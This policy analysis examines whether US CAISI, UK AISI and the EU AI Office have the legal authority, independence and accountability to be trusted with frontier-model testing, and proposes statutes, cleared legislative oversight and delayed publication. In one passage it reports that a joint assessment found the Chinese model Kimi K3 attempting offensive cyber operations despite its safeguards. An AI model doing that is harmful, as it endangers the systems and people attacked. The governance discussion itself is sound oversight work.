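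Four tests help to judge whether an institute should be trusted with sensitive information. Legal authority means that a law sets the institute's mandate, so ministers can't quietly change or end it. Independence from companies means that developers can't influence what the institute tests, finds or reports. Independence from politicians means that a minister can't dismiss an evaluator or hold back a finding because it is inconvenient. Accountability means that legislators and the public can find out whether the institute does its job well. No institute can fully pass all four, because officials are harder to hold to account when nobody can dismiss them, and an institute that keeps sensitive information secret can't tell the public everything.

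### CAISI's authority and independence

CAISI acts lawfully, since federal law allows NIST to research AI and develop voluntary standards, but no statute establishes the centre itself. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and renamed it under President Trump, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. At the renaming, Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" introduced in the name of national security. The centre's purpose changed along with its name, without a vote in Congress, and a future secretary could close it without one too.

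Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at a frontier developer has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its account of the June export controls illustrates the problem. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to the article, the decision came out of a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations had little apparent influence on it.

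CAISI doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. It gets $10 million a year from Congress and has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. Companies can still shape the rules it works under. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework for covered frontier models, which the public has never seen. In early October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a new task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

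Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is one of the leaders of the White House AI task force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that he may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. CAISI could then be testing models against standards that the models' developers wrote. Developers know their systems better than anyone, but they would have an interest in writing standards that their next model can pass.

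CAISI's weakest point is its independence from politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet, a department official told reporters that everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

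Control of the centre has also moved toward the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in about April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage CAISI with him. By 12 October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

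Two former officials described an informal reporting line to the Associated Press, in the November story that ABC News carried, and this may be the same change at a different stage. An informal line is worse in that it may leave no record of who gave an instruction.

Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI result, and the June episode suggests that a centre far from the president gets ignored. But the White House needs to be close to CAISI only for urgent warnings, so NIST could still decide which test results the centre publishes, even if the centre's leaders brief the president's staff every day.

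### What the American government withholds

In June 2026, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the background as growing concern that advanced models could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

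Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but it doesn't explain why the US government has stopped publishing other information that would be of no use to a hacker. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. CAISI also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, as Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick, even though it was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate" under the administration's AI Action Plan.

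One exception to this silence is a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which was published on NIST's website in July. The institutes found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A single exception isn't enough to establish the policy behind it, but it shows that CAISI can publish a useful cyber finding without publishing a method of attack.

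Members of both parties in Congress have asked for more openness. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, contains a letter of 30 June in which Budd, a Republican, accepted the NSA's new role but asked for CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) reported that five Democratic senators asked the administration on 3 August to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. Members of Congress can't compel an answer by letter, though a committee can do so by subpoena.

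The framework for covered frontier models has had even less outside scrutiny. The White House finished it by the August deadline and didn't classify it, but according to The Next Web, an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", without giving a security reason. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations from the left and the right had by then written to ask for its release.

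There is a case for keeping parts of the document private, since they might reveal how agencies store a model or which capabilities worry them. But the document should also contain any limits on the government's own use of a company's model. Without seeing the text, outsiders cannot tell whether such limits exist or what happens to a developer that declines to take part. The administration could publish those rules and leave out the classified threshold.

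### UK AISI inside government

UK AISI has no founding statute either, so a prime minister can move it without an Act of Parliament. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished its parent department, DSIT, and shared out the department's work. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* confirms that responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments.

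The government's reason, as a Labour peer put it in Computer Weekly, was that AI requires a "whole-of-government approach from the centre". The Institute for Government, a think tank, called breaking up the department a mistake because three departments now have to work out who does what. The move may have helped the AI safety institute. Its November letter went straight to the prime minister, who had it published the next day.

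Ministers have considered a law on testing several times without passing one. Peter Kyle, technology secretary until September 2025, had promised to put the companies' voluntary commitments on "a statutory footing" and make the companies release safety data, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. By July 2025 the government's position had changed. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told the House of Lords the same in October.

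The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in March 2026 that the institute needed no more powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong (Hersey, 2026, *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*). In August, after several incidents with AI agents, he told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. By October he was refusing to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

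Regulation at the point of use works for a hospital's chatbot but doesn't cover a model that only its developer uses. Narayan's confidence in quick legislation is more plausible, since Parliament can pass an emergency law within days. Such a law would still need a draft, a regulator and some power over companies in California, which take longer to prepare. He also argued that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese said this overstated the law, and the models Britain most needs to test come from abroad anyway.

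Without a law requiring access, any developer can refuse it to the institute. In 2024 a Commons committee reported that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The committee wanted the government to name them. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" because of commercial and security sensitivities, though the institute aims to publish results where possible.

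Ministers have been more forthcoming when the news was good. In April, Narayan himself revealed that the institute had tested Claude Mythos, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release. Neither statement caused obvious harm, which weakens the case for a general refusal. The refusal mostly helps companies that decline to take part, because bad publicity is one of the few penalties available in a voluntary system and the government has chosen not to use it.

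The government also does business with the companies its institute tests. In February 2025, when it renamed the institute, it signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services, as Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered model credits to a planned government laboratory. There is no sign that this has softened any result, and the institute published an unflattering report on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in August. The greater risk is that a minister who depends on a company's help will want the company's problems handled quietly.

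UK AISI's closeness to ministers gives it influence that CAISI lacks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer. Someone in both roles can get a warning to the prime minister quickly, but she also helps run an institute that may have to tell him he is wrong. The November letter isn't strong evidence of independence, because it supported the argument Burnham made to a parliamentary committee the same day. A stronger test of independence would be a finding that a model already used in British public services was unsafe.

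Parliament has struggled to question the institute. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, about a meeting the committee had requested in July. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. The National Cyber Security Centre (2026) was quicker that summer, replying on 16 July to the Treasury Committee's letter of 25 June about frontier models. Answering a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, and the institute was changing departments and dealing with its own testing incident. But a need for secrecy can't explain the difference, because the cyber centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

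### What a statute changes in the European Union

The European Commission also created the EU AI Office by executive decision, in January 2024, but the AI Act gives the Commission duties that it can't drop by itself. It could rename the office or merge it with another, but it would still have to supervise the most advanced models unless the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. When the Commission wanted to postpone parts of the Act, it had to propose this publicly, whereas President Trump could end the American reporting duty by himself.

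The EU AI Act also provides some outside checks. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI developers, can formally alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is subject to similar checks.

The AI Office has a basis in statute but is not independent of politicians, because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants to attract AI investment. The law also did not bring early access to the newest restricted models. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got only an older Mythos model in September. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so the case is little evidence of how well the AI Office uses its own powers, but it does show that a company can avoid most European duties by keeping a model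 out of Europe. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so its enforcement record is too short to judge.

### Candour, secrecy and staff

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that companies tell a partner more than they would tell a regulator. Anthropic's experience supports them. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company's work with the two institutes grew from initial consultations into access at various stages of a model's development. But this is the account of an unusually cooperative company, which a year later left UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1.

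A law could remove developers' ability to refuse access without ending the partnership. It might require only that developers give the institute access to each new leading model for a set number of weeks before release, and leave the rest to agreement. Some companies would then offer only the minimum, but others would still have reason to volunteer more, since the institutes offer expertise they can't buy. A guaranteed minimum seems worth some loss of goodwill, because the developers most likely to refuse access are probably the ones officials know least about.

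Secrecy that protects the public from a dangerous method can also hide an institute's failures. UK AISI made its testing incident public in August. If CAISI had a similar accident in a classified test, the public might never hear of it, and other testers couldn't learn from the mistake. The US agencies that defenders of secrecy would rely on to review the accident answer to the same president as CAISI.

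The turn toward security has brought the institutes closer to people with classified knowledge. In a February 2025 letter, DSIT described how UK AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess dual-use scientific capabilities and builds on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, saw a drawback in the shift from making AI reliable and ethical to fighting security threats and crime. The narrower focus is defensible for a body that holds dangerous information, because other regulators can study bias or harm to consumers using the public version of a product, without access to an unreleased model.

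The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that the partnership with the defence laboratory signals a turn toward using frontier AI in defence, even though the vulnerabilities of these systems themselves threaten national security. An institute that depends on the defence ministry for expertise may find it awkward to report that one of the ministry's own systems is unsafe. The narrowing has also gone further in Washington than in London. CAISI's task list leaves out loss of control over AI, which UK AISI put at the centre of its November letter.

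Recruits from industry bring similar difficulties. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's alignment work, and few people without such a background could judge a frontier model well. Burns's removal shows that a former employer can also be a political liability. A blanket ban on industry experience would therefore protect an institute's reputation but make it less competent.

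People also move the other way. In 2026 Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. The government at first agreed to let him stay on as chair. In a letter dated 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA at about that time, and Byrne asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and technology companies.

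ARIA doesn't test models for the government, so an evaluator who left UK AISI for a developer would take more sensitive knowledge than someone leaving ARIA, including what rivals' unreleased models can do and how the government tests them. Institutes can require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep them away from a former employer's models, and impose a waiting period before they move to a developer. Open-weight models catch up with a rival's cyber capabilities in four to seven months, so a six-month wait would cover most of the time that knowledge of those capabilities stays valuable. A two-year wait would protect the tests better but would probably drive away the people the institutes most need.

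### A founding statute

The House bill that would write CAISI into law also calls for a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reported that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's task of promoting growth could conflict with safety. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would keep the centre in the Commerce Department but have it license private auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

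A statute would make CAISI harder to close, but it might not make the centre publish more. In 1986 Congress made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for firing live ammunition at new weapons and vehicles, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. The Pentagon has still scrapped the office's public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A law for CAISI would need to specify what the centre must publish and by when, and Congress would have to be willing to enforce it.

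The law should also require the president to give Congress written reasons for dismissing the centre's head. This is a modest protection. A similar rule covers the inspectors general who investigate federal agencies, but Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice.

Britain has a better precedent in the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's official economic forecasts. A 2011 Act gives it complete discretion over how it produces them. Ministers see the forecasts early but can't change them. A similar law could keep UK AISI in the Cabinet Office, where it has a quick route to the prime minister, while giving its director the final decision on what a test found. Ministers could then delay publication of dangerous details but couldn't change the findings.

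### Cleared oversight and delayed publication

Some evidence will have to stay secret, but a committee of legislators can read it on the public's behalf. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, already sees secret material from GCHQ and the other intelligence agencies. The committee and the prime minister could extend its remit to UK AISI's classified work by amending the memorandum between them, without a new law. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, which is a drawback now that the institute works for the prime minister's own department.

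In the United States, the intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while the science and commerce committees deal with CAISI. No single committee can easily compare what the two agencies found in the same model, so joint briefings would help. A legislator who learns in secret that a test failed can't tell voters about it but can question officials, withhold funding or press for a public statement.

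Delayed publication would let outsiders check more of the work. The schedule below is an illustration, and no institute uses it.

| Information | When the public sees it |
|---|---|
| That a test took place, its dates and its broad subject | On the day the model is released |
| That a developer refused access | On the day the model is released |
| The main result, with the time and money spent on the test | At most three months after release |
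| The method and transcripts, without usable attacks | When comparable open-weight models are available |
| Working attacks and dangerous biological methods | Never; the cleared committee can read them |

Under this schedule, officials who wanted to hold a result back for longer would have to give the cleared committee a reason and a new date. The schedule would also have made the access dispute of September 2026 easier to follow, because the institute would have announced on 1 September that it had not received Mythos 5.1. Three months may still be too long when defenders need to act, so an institute should publish sooner whenever a warning would help defenders more than attackers. Models that a company only uses internally have no release date, so the schedule for them would have to start when the test ends.

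### An independent clearinghouse

Developers usually test their own models or choose who tests them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. A developer couldn't pick a friendly auditor or drop one after a bad report. The proposal draws partly on the independent board that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States.

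The federation prefers private auditors partly because it expects two Supreme Court decisions to weaken neutral technical oversight by agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent commissions.

The clearinghouse would largely solve the problem of companies choosing their own examiners, but only for companies that join. It would still be a federal body, so a president who can steer CAISI could probably influence which auditors receive accreditation. Most private auditors couldn't see classified intelligence, and each additional one with access to an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak. The plan is therefore better suited to checking companies' public claims, such as that a product's safeguards work, than to receiving the first warning of a dangerous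 capability.
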